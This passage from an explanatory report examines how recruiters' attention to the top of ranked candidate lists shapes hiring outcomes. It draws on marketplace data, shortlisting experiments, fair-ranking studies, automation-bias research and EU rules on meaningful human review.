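| The same, but without the platform's own "Best Match" labels | 1.25% | 3.92% | 2.67 points |

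When applications stayed in the usual order, employers could not see which workers had boosted their applications by bidding for a high place. Those workers were still twice as likely to get the job as workers who had not bid, and this gap of 1.52 points comes from self-selection. Putting their applications at the top without a label widened the gap by 0.89 points, and adding the label widened it by another 0.23 points. Position therefore accounts for about four fifths of the effect of boosting. Removing the "Best Match" labels made no detectable difference.

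The researchers' preferred analysis compares applications for the same job and adjusts for differences between workers. The estimated total effect of boosting is 1.2 percentage points, a 41% increase in the chance of a hire, and position again accounts for about four fifths of it.

The 41% somewhat overstates what boosted applicants gained, because it measures the gap between boosted and ordinary applications, which widened partly because ordinary applicants did worse. In the table, the boosted applicants' chance of a job rose by about 30%, from 3.02% to 3.93%, while everyone else's fell by about 14%. Employers made no more hires in total, so the top places mostly moved jobs from some workers to others. The researchers also found no detectable change in how long hiring took, how much employers spent or how they rated the people they hired.

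Some evidence suggests that the matches improved. In *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, LaMontagne reports that employers who could see which applications were boosted were more likely to rehire the same worker later, but doesn't say how much more likely.

These employers had a reason to look beyond the top few applicants, since talking to several people helps an employer bargain over pay. Their lists were also fairly short, with a median of 13 applications. Yet boosting raised the chance of a hire in all 12 broad job categories on the platform, and helped newcomers and experienced workers by similar percentages. The results don't show how much moving up one place helps, because Filippas and colleagues don't report how far up each boosted application moved.

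### More interviews, but no better odds in them

Position alone raised an applicant's chance of an interview by 2.7 percentage points, or about 20%. Position and the label together raised it by 3.8 points, or 29%. But among applicants an employer interviewed for the same job, boosting had no detectable effect on who got the job. Similarly, on Expedia, hotels near the top got more clicks but not more bookings per click.

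Filippas and colleagues think this explains why strong applicants are the ones who pay for a high place. Suppose a high place brings two workers ten extra interviews each. If one is hired after 30% of interviews and the other after 5%, the stronger worker gains three jobs on average and the weaker one gains half a job, for the same price. If employers hired straight from the top of the list, the weaker worker would have just as much reason to buy a high place.

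Hires rose by 41% and interviews by only 29%, but the two percentages should match if every hire follows an interview and interviewees' chances of being hired stay the same. One possible explanation is that some employers interviewed only the top applicant and hired them if they seemed good enough. Position strongly influences those hires, but the researchers' test would miss this because it compared people interviewed for the same job. Some employers may also have hired people without a recorded interview.

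### Picking a shortlist

The marketplace data show that position matters to employers, but they show little about when it matters most. Fabris, Rus and colleagues looked into this in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* by varying the task. They paid 142 people in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs each, picking one or three people from a list of 10 or 20. This produced more than 10,000 decisions to shortlist someone or not. The candidates were invented, but their skills, qualifications and past jobs came from real adverts. Other people had already rated how well each candidate fitted the job, without seeing names, employers or universities, and the rankings used these ratings.

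The table shows what share of picks came from the lower half of the list.

| What varied | More picks from the lower half | Fewer picks from the lower half |
|---|---|---|
| How much candidates differed in fit | 31% (similar) | 18% (varied widely) |
| Candidate profiles | 27% (fully open) | 22% (collapsed) |
| Number of candidates | 26% (ten) | 23% (twenty) |
| Number to pick | 26% (three) | 23% (one) |
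| Whether participants read that an AI had selected the candidates | 25% (no) | 24% (yes) |

If all the candidates were equally good and participants ignored the order, half of the picks would come from the lower half of the list. The share was well below that in every condition, but position bias doesn't account for the whole gap. For a job with widely varying candidates, such as front-end developer, the researchers wrote eight strong profiles, four middling ones and eight weak ones. Someone who read all twenty with equal care would still pick mostly from the upper half of a list sorted by fit, so the 18% figure is weak evidence that participants neglected the lower half.

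The 31% is better evidence of a position effect. For jobs such as driver or warehouse specialist, the researchers designed all twenty candidates to be about equally suitable, so a careful reader should have picked close to half from the lower part of the list. The raters still saw some differences between the candidates, which may explain part of the shortfall.

The comparison between open and collapsed profiles is the cleanest in the table, because both groups chose from the same lists. With collapsed profiles, participants saw each candidate's name, latest job and latest degree, and had to click for the rest. With open profiles, they could read everything by scrolling, and they picked candidates from the lower half more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, because open profiles make the page longer. The effects of the number of candidates and the number of picks were smaller,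 and chance could plausibly explain both on this measure (p = 0.06 and 0.07). Both effects were statistically significant on a second measure, the average rank of the chosen candidates.

Half of the participants read that the list contained the top candidates "selected by an AI out of 100 applicants". Reading this had no detectable effect on how far down the list they picked. The other half read nothing about where the list came from, and many of them may have assumed that a computer had sorted it anyway.

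Most of the participants were probably not recruiters, so Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with hiring experience think aloud while doing a shorter version of the task. Some had taken part in only a few recruitment processes, and one in more than a thousand. Most worked down the list from the top, while two moved both down and up. Some marked or memorised a strong candidate early on, compared the others with that person, and switched to a better candidate if they found one. This strategy differs from the cascade model, in which a reader stops at the first satisfactory option.

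Four of the 12 said that neither the order nor the candidates' backgrounds would affect their choice. One of them insisted on looking at every profile, which is easy to do with ten candidates. Five pointed out that recruiters read the top candidates more closely because they have little time. Most thought the ranker had sorted people by years of experience or number of matching skills, but it had used an overall rating of fit. A recruiter who makes this mistake might stop early, thinking that everyone further down has less experience.

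### Reading everyone, or stopping at enough

The effect of the order depends on whether the recruiter reads the whole list. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) draws on work with the human resources staff of a large European company. The staff aimed to spend about one minute on each candidate, and sometimes read the whole list and sometimes only part of it. They could tell which candidates were better, but were mainly looking for people who met the minimum requirements.

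Alvarez and colleagues describe two ways of choosing *k* candidates. In a "best-*k*" search, the recruiter scores everyone and takes the *k* highest. A "good-*k*" search ends as soon as the recruiter has found *k* candidates who meet the minimum requirement.

Suppose 200 people apply, 60 of them meet the minimum, and the recruiter wants ten. If each application takes a minute to read, a best-*k* search takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the order is random, a good-*k* search ends after about 33 candidates on average, which saves more than two and a half hours. But the recruiter never reads the applications of the other 50 suitable people, and the ten who go through are no better on average than those 50. A good ranker reduces this problem by putting stronger candidates first. At the company, however, staff chose the order themselves from the options in their software and could sort by surname,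 which would give an applicant called Abbott a large advantage over an equally good one called Young.

If the recruiter applies the same standard throughout a best-*k* search, the order of candidates matters only for breaking ties. Alvarez and colleagues also simulated a recruiter whose judgement becomes less consistent with fatigue. Similar candidates could then get different scores because of where they were in the list, even when the final selection met a quota for a protected group. The simulation doesn't measure how tired real recruiters get.

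### What fair ranking tries to share out

If employers mostly choose from the top, a ranker that places one group slightly lower can deprive its members of many opportunities. Fair-ranking researchers try to prevent this by controlling each group's exposure, which is the attention it is expected to get from its positions in the list under a model of how people browse.

The six applicants have relevance scores from 0.80 down to 0.75. If the top three belong to one group and the bottom three to another, the groups' average scores are 0.79 and 0.76, a difference of about 4%. But if attention is proportional to 1/log(1 + rank), the lower group gets 45% less exposure. A fair ranking would mix the two groups so that their exposure is closer to equal, or closer to proportional to their relevance.

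*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) gives the usual argument for measuring exposure, that top-ranked candidates get far more attention from recruiters whether or not they are hired. It also points out that a ranker can score well on overall accuracy while consistently placing one group lower. But exposure is calculated from a formula that assumes how recruiters browse, so it would equal real attention only if they browsed that way. Even then, equal attention would lead to equal shortlisting only if recruiters judged both groups alike.

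LinkedIn tested a fair ranking on its recruitment platform. According to Fabris and colleagues, the ranking improved fairness measures without affecting business results. The test didn't measure whether hiring became more equal, so the best evidence on that question comes from experiments.

### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

In the shortlisting experiment, half of the candidates had European names and half had names common in countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan or Turkey. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally suitable and showed each participant lists in three kinds of order. The first sorted all candidates by fit. The second moved Europeans up by giving each place to the best remaining European with probability 0.8 and to the best remaining non-European with probability 0.2. The third reversed these probabilities to move non-Europeans up.

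Sorting by fit gave European and non-European candidates almost equal exposure, and the other orders favored opposite groups by equal amounts. The shortlists didn't follow this pattern. The table shows how much less likely non-European candidates were to be shortlisted than European candidates.

| Order of the list | All conditions | Conditions with strong position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Europeans moved up | 22% lower | 41% lower |
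| Sorted by fit | 12% lower | 19% lower |
| Non-Europeans moved up | 1% lower | 2% lower |

Ranking Europeans higher gave them a large advantage, while ranking non-Europeans higher only brought them level with Europeans. In conditions where picks were less concentrated at the top of the list, the order made little difference between the groups. Non-Europeans then had a 4% disadvantage when ranked lower and none when ranked higher.

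Fabris and colleagues suggest that recruiters look closely only at candidates who seem promising enough to be worth the effort, and that a foreign background and a low rank both make a candidate seem less promising. If so, a high rank might help a foreign candidate less than a local one. The researchers didn't track what participants read, so they couldn't test this directly.

A simpler explanation, which fits most of the figures, is that moving up the list helped both groups by similar amounts, but non-Europeans started at a disadvantage. They were already 12% less likely to be picked when the list was sorted by fit. Moving Europeans up added 10 percentage points to that disadvantage, and moving non-Europeans up removed 11. Even with strong position bias, the changes were fairly similar, at 22 and 17 points. Most of the benefit to non-Europeans therefore offset their existing disadvantage.

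That disadvantage fell on non-European candidates whose education and jobs were in their country of origin, who made the shortlist 12% of the time. Those who had studied and worked in Europe made it 18% of the time, compared with 17% for Europeans, so names alone don't explain the disadvantage. The researchers had also given the recent migrants less common wording, such as "production worker" for a factory operative, because newcomers may not know the usual terms. Presumably because of this wording, the earlier raters scored them slightly lower than long-term residents (3.04 against 3.28 out of 5) even with employers and universities hidden. The experiment can't show how much of the shortlisting gap came from the wording and how much from the unfamiliar organisations.

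The interviews suggest the organisations and locations matter too. Four of the 12 recruiters said they would look for people who lived near the job, and others worried about language or knowledge of local regulations. Ranking a candidate higher doesn't address these concerns. Some may be legitimate for a particular job, but a recruiter who doesn't check could reject someone who speaks the language well.

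The reorderings were much cruder than the methods companies are likely to use, and a list with one group filling the top may have looked odd. The participants also had no employer to please. Real recruiters might worry more about whether a candidate would fit in, which could make the disadvantage larger. They might also have had training against discrimination, which could make it smaller.

### Ten workers on one page

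*Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports an experiment on gender in which fair ranking had clear benefits, but these depended on the job and on the other candidates in the list. The experiment used three lists of ten people from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with everyday jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women in the lower half. The researchers deliberately looked for lists like this, so reordering could help more than it would on a typical page.

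In the study, 1,079 Americans chose four people from each list, in order of preference, to help with moving house, staffing an event or shopping. Participants saw TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a fair order that put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. All ten candidates fitted on one screen, so nobody had to scroll. The table shows the percentage of choices that went to women, who made up 30% of each list.

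| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit order | Random | Fair | All four choices: TaskRabbit order | Random | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

The fair order had a large effect on whom people chose first and a much smaller one on which four candidates they chose overall. For moving jobs, it nearly tripled women's share of first choices but raised their share of all choices by only about 5 points. This makes sense if people who have to pick four of ten visible candidates look at most of them. The choices of an employer hiring one person would be closer to the first-choice figures. Random order also produced a good part of the improvement, which suggests that much of it came from no longer ranking the women near the bottom.

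The fair order helped the women most when their profiles were similar to the men's. In one list, nobody had completed more than two tasks, and TaskRabbit had put the women in the last three places. For moving jobs, the fair order raised their share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, most of the men had far more experience, and several had done hundreds of tasks. The women's share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. In the remaining list, the women compared well with the men and already got well over 30% of choices in TaskRabbit's order. The fair order raised their share for moving and shopping but slightly lowered it for event staffing.

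Sühr and colleagues repeated the experiment with the genders swapped to check whether employers treated men and women alike. Three men now had the profiles and positions that the women had held. The fair order raised the men's share of choices too. Employers chose the men slightly more often than they had chosen the women for moving jobs (30.9% against 28.5%), but less often for event staffing and shopping. A higher position therefore helped whichever gender was in the minority, but preferences about which gender suits which job remained.

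In about 12% of a sample of 100 longer written explanations, participants said they had deliberately tried to balance men and women. A few chose candidates from the bottom of the list to give newcomers a chance, or favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in the next. Such choices would weaken the link between exposure and outcomes, because these participants were already correcting for an unbalanced list.

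### Recruiters who look at a hundred CVs

Professional recruiters can go much further down a list than people searching the web. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy, rather than sorting applications, and are usually told to find 15 to 25 people.

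For each job, the recruiters viewed 105.7 CVs on average, clicked on 23.7 and contacted 22.95 people. A CV counted as viewed if the recruiter saw its short summary in a list of results. The recruiters viewed about ten times as many entries as a page of web results holds, probably in part because someone who has to find 20 candidates can't stop at the first good one.

For each job, an algorithm first recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters skipped these recommendations for 21,695 jobs and relied on their own searches. For the other 37,070, they looked at the recommendations and usually then searched for more people. Kaya and Bogers compared how often women and men came up, relative to their numbers in the database. A ratio of 0.85 means that if 1% of the men were contacted about a job, 0.85% of the women were.

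| Candidates | Recommendations skipped | Recommendations checked |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.854 |

Across all jobs, the ratio was 0.642 for the algorithm's 100 recommendations and 0.699 for the highest-ranked of them, counting only as many as the recruiter contacted. In this case, the top of the list was slightly more balanced than the rest, but automatically contacting the top candidates would still have reached fewer women than the recruiters did.

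In both columns, women made up a larger share of the candidates contacted than of those viewed. Kaya and Bogers think that closer scrutiny made the choices fairer, and that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender, so a recruiter would have had to guess who was a woman from the rest of the CV. The searches and the algorithm may also have underrated women, so that the women who did appear were stronger on average than the men who appeared.

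The researchers conclude that combining recommendations with manual searches gives the fairest results. The evidence for this is weak because the study is quasi-experimental. Recruiters chose whether to check the recommendations, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so jobs were not randomly assigned to the two columns. If recruiters tended to skip the recommendations for electricians and check them for receptionists, the jobs where they checked them would involve more women even if the recommendations had no influence.

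The algorithm's lists suggest that something like this happened. It produced recommendations for every job, including those where the recruiter ignored them. The ratio in these lists was 0.659 for the checked jobs and 0.642 overall, which implies about 0.61 for the skipped ones. So the lists for the two kinds of job differed by about 0.05 before any recruiter acted. The ratios for contacted candidates differ by 0.041 (the paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its table), so the types of job involved could account for the whole difference.

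Comparing women with all the men in the database also doesn't account for whether they are qualified for the job. A separate analysis by occupation partly corrects for this, and women still had the lower contact rate in 74 of the 87 job categories, including some that employ mostly women, such as nursing (0.87) and childcare (0.73). Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation in gender balance. Lists with a more even gender balance didn't get fewer positive replies from candidates.

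Recruiters may not notice an imbalance while they work. Job seekers, recruiters and company representatives discussed imaginary lists heavily skewed toward one group in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an earlier study by the same two researchers. Some objected to the lists and others tried to explain how they could have arisen, but none of the recruiters considered whether they would notice such a list themselves. A recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time may find it hard to tell a biased list from a field with few women.

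### The candidate just before

The order of candidates can change employers' judgement even when they read every application in full. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to policy, asked about 150 reviewers to score job applicants' answers to work-related questions from one to five stars. The answers came from 80 real applicants, whose names were removed, and each reviewer saw them in a different random order.

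An average answer scored higher if the one just before it was poor and lower if it was excellent. The boost after a poor answer was the stronger effect, and it extended to the next two or three answers. Being read first also raised the average score, from 3.35 to 3.52. Many applicants had similar scores, so a difference this small separated the best candidate from the one in 12th place, who was on the borderline for an interview.

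These reviewers worked on a research platform and weren't hiring anyone, but *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) found the same kind of contrast where much more was at stake. It covers about 29,000 interviews for a prestigious German student grant and 8,000 for jobs and internships at a large consulting firm. In both cases, the order of the candidates was close to random, and interviewers had no quota to fill. Candidates were less likely to get a "yes" vote if the previous candidate had received one, by about 15% for the grant and about 40% at the consulting firm.

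The previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate the interviewer saw. The effect was larger when the two candidates were alike, for example in gender or field of study, and smaller after a longer break. It also shrank as interviewers met more candidates, which helps explain why the two settings differed, since interviewers saw twelve people in a row for the grant but only three at the firm. Grant interviewers could revise their ratings at the end, and the programme tried informing them about the problem, but neither removed the effect.

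Neither study used a ranked list, but the results suggest how one might affect a recruiter who reads from the top. Nearly every candidate comes just after someone slightly better, and may look worse by comparison. The top candidate doesn't have this disadvantage and may also benefit from being read first. The contrast would be small between candidates of similar quality and larger where quality drops sharply, so the first candidate below a strong group might look worse than they are.

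The Behavioural Insights Team recommends giving each reviewer a different random order, so that the same applicant doesn't always follow the strongest one. This works when several reviewers score every applicant and the employer averages their scores. With a single reviewer, someone still has to follow the strongest applicant, but it is no longer the same kind of applicant each time.

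## Is neglect of low-ranked options over-reliance on automation?

Someone who skips the lower ranks is relying on the ranker, but this is over-reliance only if the ranker isn't accurate enough to justify skipping them. In experiments, people often rely less on an algorithm when it gets worse, though not always by the right amount. Most of these experiments showed participants every option, so they are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of which options people leave unopened.

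### Acting on bad advice and missing what the software missed

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) applies the concept to hiring software, using a definition by Mosier and colleagues that separates two errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, such as when a pilot overlooks a real fire because the warning light stayed off.

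In hiring, an employer makes a commission error by interviewing an unsuitable applicant because the software recommended them. Failing to open an excellent applicant's file because it is ranked 60th is closer to an omission error. The employer doesn't agree with the low ranking, since they never consider the applicant.

The employer's situation is not quite the same as the pilot's. When a warning light stays off, the pilot has no reason to think about the engine, whereas the employer knows that there are more applications further down and that the ranker scored them lower. Skipping them is partly a way of following the ranking, but the employer hasn't checked the ranking against anything in those applications.

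Researchers often measure over-reliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice. That count includes only cases that somebody judged, so it leaves out low-ranked options that nobody looked at. Employers are also less likely to discover that they overlooked a good candidate ranked low (an omission error) than that they shortlisted a weak candidate ranked high (a commission error), because the interview may reveal the second mistake.

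### A test of appropriate reliance

Leaving an application unopened can be reasonable, since reading it may take more effort than it is worth. One way to tell reasonable neglect from over-reliance is to make the ranker worse and see whether people pay more attention to the low ranks. Suppose a recruiter opens the top ten of 100 applications, and the ranker usually puts eight of the ten best applicants there. If a new ranker puts only three there, a recruiter who relies on it appropriately should open more than ten. A recruiter who still opens ten is following a habit or hasn't noticed the change.

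The test has to measure attention, because people can choose lower-ranked options more often without changing how much they read. For example, someone might always read all ten options and pick the best. If a good ranker puts the best option first 60% of the time and a bad one does so 20% of the time, this person will pick the top option 60% of the time with the good ranker and 20% with the bad one.

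Someone can pass the test and still read the wrong amount. A recruiter who goes from 10 applications to 12 has responded to the worse ranker, but perhaps should have read 40. People who got degraded search results also read further, but usually not far enough.

People also need to be able to find out that the ranker has changed. Those who can't tell will fail the test without being careless, though low-ranked applicants are affected just as they would be by carelessness. The test works best when opening another option takes little effort, because when it takes a lot, a worse ranker can be a good reason to read less.

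### Choosing lower without taking longer

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, varied the quality of the ranker directly. The 284 participants first answered a question that revealed their attitude to risk. They then chose from lists of ten lotteries, each with some chance of paying $10, $5 or nothing. Lotteries are convenient because a researcher who knows someone's attitude to risk can estimate what each lottery is worth to them.

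Two algorithms each selected ten lotteries from a set of 20 and ranked them. The aligned algorithm put the lotteries worth most to the participant first. The biased one also favoured lotteries that would cost the platform less to pay out, much as a shop might promote products with a high profit margin. Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. The screen showed whether they were using "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2", but not how the two differed.

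Participants chose the top-ranked lottery 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% of the time with the biased one. Their average choice was about two places lower in the ranking with the biased algorithm, but they spent almost the same time on each choice (17.9 seconds with the aligned algorithm and 18.1 with the biased one).

The drop to 21.3% shows that participants weren't just taking whatever came first. But it could have happened without more attention to the low ranks, because the biased algorithm had moved better lotteries down the list. The unchanged time suggests that participants read about as much in both cases and judged what they read. If so, they failed the test, although their choices did adapt. Time is a rough measure, however, because someone could spend 18 seconds reading three lotteries carefully or skimming all ten.

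Participants could also have read less with the aligned algorithm, since its top-ranked lottery was its best estimate of what they would prefer. They rejected that lottery more than half of the time. Some may have been right to do so, because a single question about risk is unlikely to capture a person's tastes exactly.

Even someone who read every list to the end could have lost out with the biased algorithm, because it also selected which ten of the 20 lotteries appeared. For risk-neutral participants, choices were worth about $0.57 less with the biased algorithm than with the aligned one, out of roughly $6. A recruiter who reads about all 100 candidates that a system displays likewise can't correct for the other 900 being left out.

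After 20 choices, participants could spend up to $1 to raise their chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten. On average they paid a net 14 cents towards the aligned algorithm, so as a group they had noticed a difference. But the amount each person paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from the aligned algorithm. People who can't judge a ranker's quality will find it hard to adjust how they read its rankings.

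### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model in which better AI can lead to worse hiring decisions, much as AI advice led to worse decisions by the doctor who stopped running tests. In a simplified version, a recruiter can always find the right decision by reading an application carefully, but dislikes the effort as much as a 20% risk of being wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it carries a 25% risk, so the recruiter reads every application and gets every decision right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so the recruiter follows it and gets 15% of decisions wrong.

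Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. The applications came from a survey in which real people had taken a maths test, so each judgement had a correct answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three versions of it, and the instructions included their version's accuracy. The table shows results for the last 32 applications, after a practice phase with feedback.

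| Recruiter's AI | Accuracy of the AI alone | Recruiter followed the AI | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 s |
| "Bad" | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 s |
| "Good" | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 s |
| "Perfect" | over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 s |

These recruiters passed the test in the sense that they spent about 11 seconds longer on each application with the bad AI than with the good one, and followed its advice less often. The time difference seems to reflect extra effort with the bad AI rather than reduced effort with the good one, since recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI.

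The extra work brought little benefit. Recruiters with the bad AI were 1 percentage point more accurate than those with the good one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). They also did better on a second measure that included their confidence in each decision, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. Recruiters with the good AI could have reached 85% by following it every time, but their own interventions brought them down to 74%. Even those who knew their AI was almost never wrong overruled it in 15% of cases. Recruiters with more experience in human resources gained less from the perfect AI than the others (11 points versus 17), probably because they trusted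 their own judgement more.

Collins also points out that the instructions varied in more than the accuracy figure. They described the good AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the bad one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the accuracy figure.

The results for the bad AI look odd in another way. Going by the figures in the table, recruiters were right about 95% of the time when this AI was wrong, but only about 69% of the time when it was right. People who were right 72% of the time without help would not normally do so well on exactly the cases the AI got wrong. The experiment needs repeating before anyone designs a hiring system around it.

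It also had no ranked list. Recruiters saw one application at a time and had to decide on each, so every application got at least a glance. With a list, a recruiter who trusts the ranker can skip low-ranked applicants entirely.

### When the AI marks each candidate

The clearest evidence that people follow biased hiring advice comes from a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a résumé written for a different job, and the AI never recommended him.

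Everyone did the first scenario without AI. In the other three, a green tick or a red cross, set by the researchers, showed whether the AI recommended each candidate. A neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI usually favoured one group, at a rate based on how often real language models had preferred white candidates in a simulation.

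Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose both white candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
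| Severely favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without AI or with a neutral one, participants showed no significant preference. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. With a severely biased AI, they sided with it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs such as sales engineer, and about 85% for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

These figures overstate how much people gave up their own judgement. The candidates were about equally good, so someone who couldn't decide lost nothing by using the ticks to break the tie. A severely biased AI ticked two of the five, and anyone who picked both counted as agreeing with it, whoever they picked third. Each participant also saw at most one scenario with severe bias, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 scenarios because participants had picked the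 unqualified candidate, which they took as a sign of inattention. Since the AI never recommended him, discarding these scenarios also removed some cases where people had gone against its advice.

But a tie-breaker that always favours the same group is still discriminatory. An employer who used such a system for hundreds of vacancies would interview many more people from one group than from an equally qualified group, even if each decision seemed harmless.

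The experiment is about commission errors. Participants had all five résumés in front of them, in no ranked order, and the AI gave explicit advice on each. A place in a list is usually weaker advice than a red cross, because an employer needn't take a rank of fourth out of 20 as a recommendation to reject someone. People might therefore resist a biased ranking more easily than biased ticks and crosses, at least for the candidates they read. A ranking could do more damage to the candidates they don't read, because they never see anything in the application that might change their minds. Wilson and colleagues didn't test either possibility, and they recommend further experiments with systems that give scores.

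### People who distrust or overrule algorithms

Other studies suggest that people are often sceptical of algorithms in hiring. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 professionals who screen applications to assess two résumés for a job, one more suitable than the other. Some received a recommendation from an algorithm, some from a human expert and some from nobody. Participants trusted the human expert's recommendations more than the algorithm's. Yet when the algorithm recommended the less suitable candidate, they made a commission error by favouring that candidate.

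People can also adjust a biased algorithm's scores without recognising the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach showed 260 German speakers eight applicants for each of two jobs and let them change each applicant's score with a slider. In the biased version, applicants with Turkish names scored ten points lower than equally qualified applicants with German names. Participants made larger changes to the biased scores than to the fair ones (p = 0.005), so they relied on the worse algorithm less, as the test requires. But the version they saw accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how much they changed the scores, and when asked directly, about 60% of those who saw the biased scores didn't report the bias. The measure counts both increases and decreases, so it doesn't show whether people corrected the right scores.

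Overruling an algorithm can make hiring worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. After a firm adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays were valuable because half of all workers left within about 14 weeks, several of which were paid training.

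The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Exceptions didn't seem to bring in more productive workers either, though the data on output were patchy. If managers had been using good private information, such as a strong impression in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

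Managers sometimes passed over a green applicant for a red one and hired the green applicant later, which allowed a more direct comparison. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them.

This study wasn't an experiment, and its data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned down an offer would therefore appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this misreading is less likely. They also warn that managers may have more useful knowledge in skilled jobs.

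These managers seem to have relied on the test too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. The colours also did little to help them decide which applications to read first, because 48% of applicants were green. With an average of 260 applicants, a full ranking would have made it much easier to stop reading near the top.

### Distrusting a ranker but still stopping early

People can distrust a ranker and still neglect the applications it ranks low, because time limits how many they can open. Trust mostly influences how they judge the applications they do open.

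Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications and time to read 20. She thinks the ranker is useless, so she expects the top 20 applicants to be no better than any other 20. She reads those 20 anyway, because starting at the top is easiest and she has no reason to avoid them. She rejects 12, so she has disagreed with the ranker in most of the cases she considered, and she would truthfully say that she doesn't trust it. But the ranking still determined which 180 people she never considered.

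A study that measured agreement would find this recruiter highly independent. But if she still read only the first 20 after someone replaced the ranker with a worse one, the test would show that she isn't adjusting to the ranker's quality. The cause would be her workload, not excessive faith in the software. Training her to be more sceptical wouldn't help, because she is sceptical already.

In line with this account, attention to the top apparently doesn't require much trust in whatever ordered the options. In the shopping game, people who knew that the order was random still clicked more on the higher products. In the shortlisting experiment, telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates had no detectable effect on how far down the list they picked.

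People's reports of their own reliance are also a poor guide to their behaviour. Some participants in the Washington experiment said the AI's recommendations had not been important to their decisions. When severe bias matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status jobs, these participants' choices differed from their choices without AI by only about 4 percentage points on average. When severe bias went against the stereotypes, the difference was about 49 points. They may have noticed and resisted only the kind of bias they expected.

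### Does opening the top of the list count as human review?

Employers sometimes say that hiring software only assists a human, who makes the final decision. If a recruiter reads 20 of 200 applications, a human has clearly reviewed those 20. Laws in the European Union and the United States suggest that the other 180 probably don't count as reviewed, but the laws don't settle the question.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. They must be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. This wording is broad enough to include skipping applicants because of their rank, but the Act doesn't require anyone to open every application. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed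 delaying them until as late as December 2027, so they probably don't bind employers yet.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that significantly affects them. If the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, they can still ask for a human to intervene. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone who has the authority to change the decision and considers the relevant data. Nobody considered any data about the 180 unread applicants except their places in the list.

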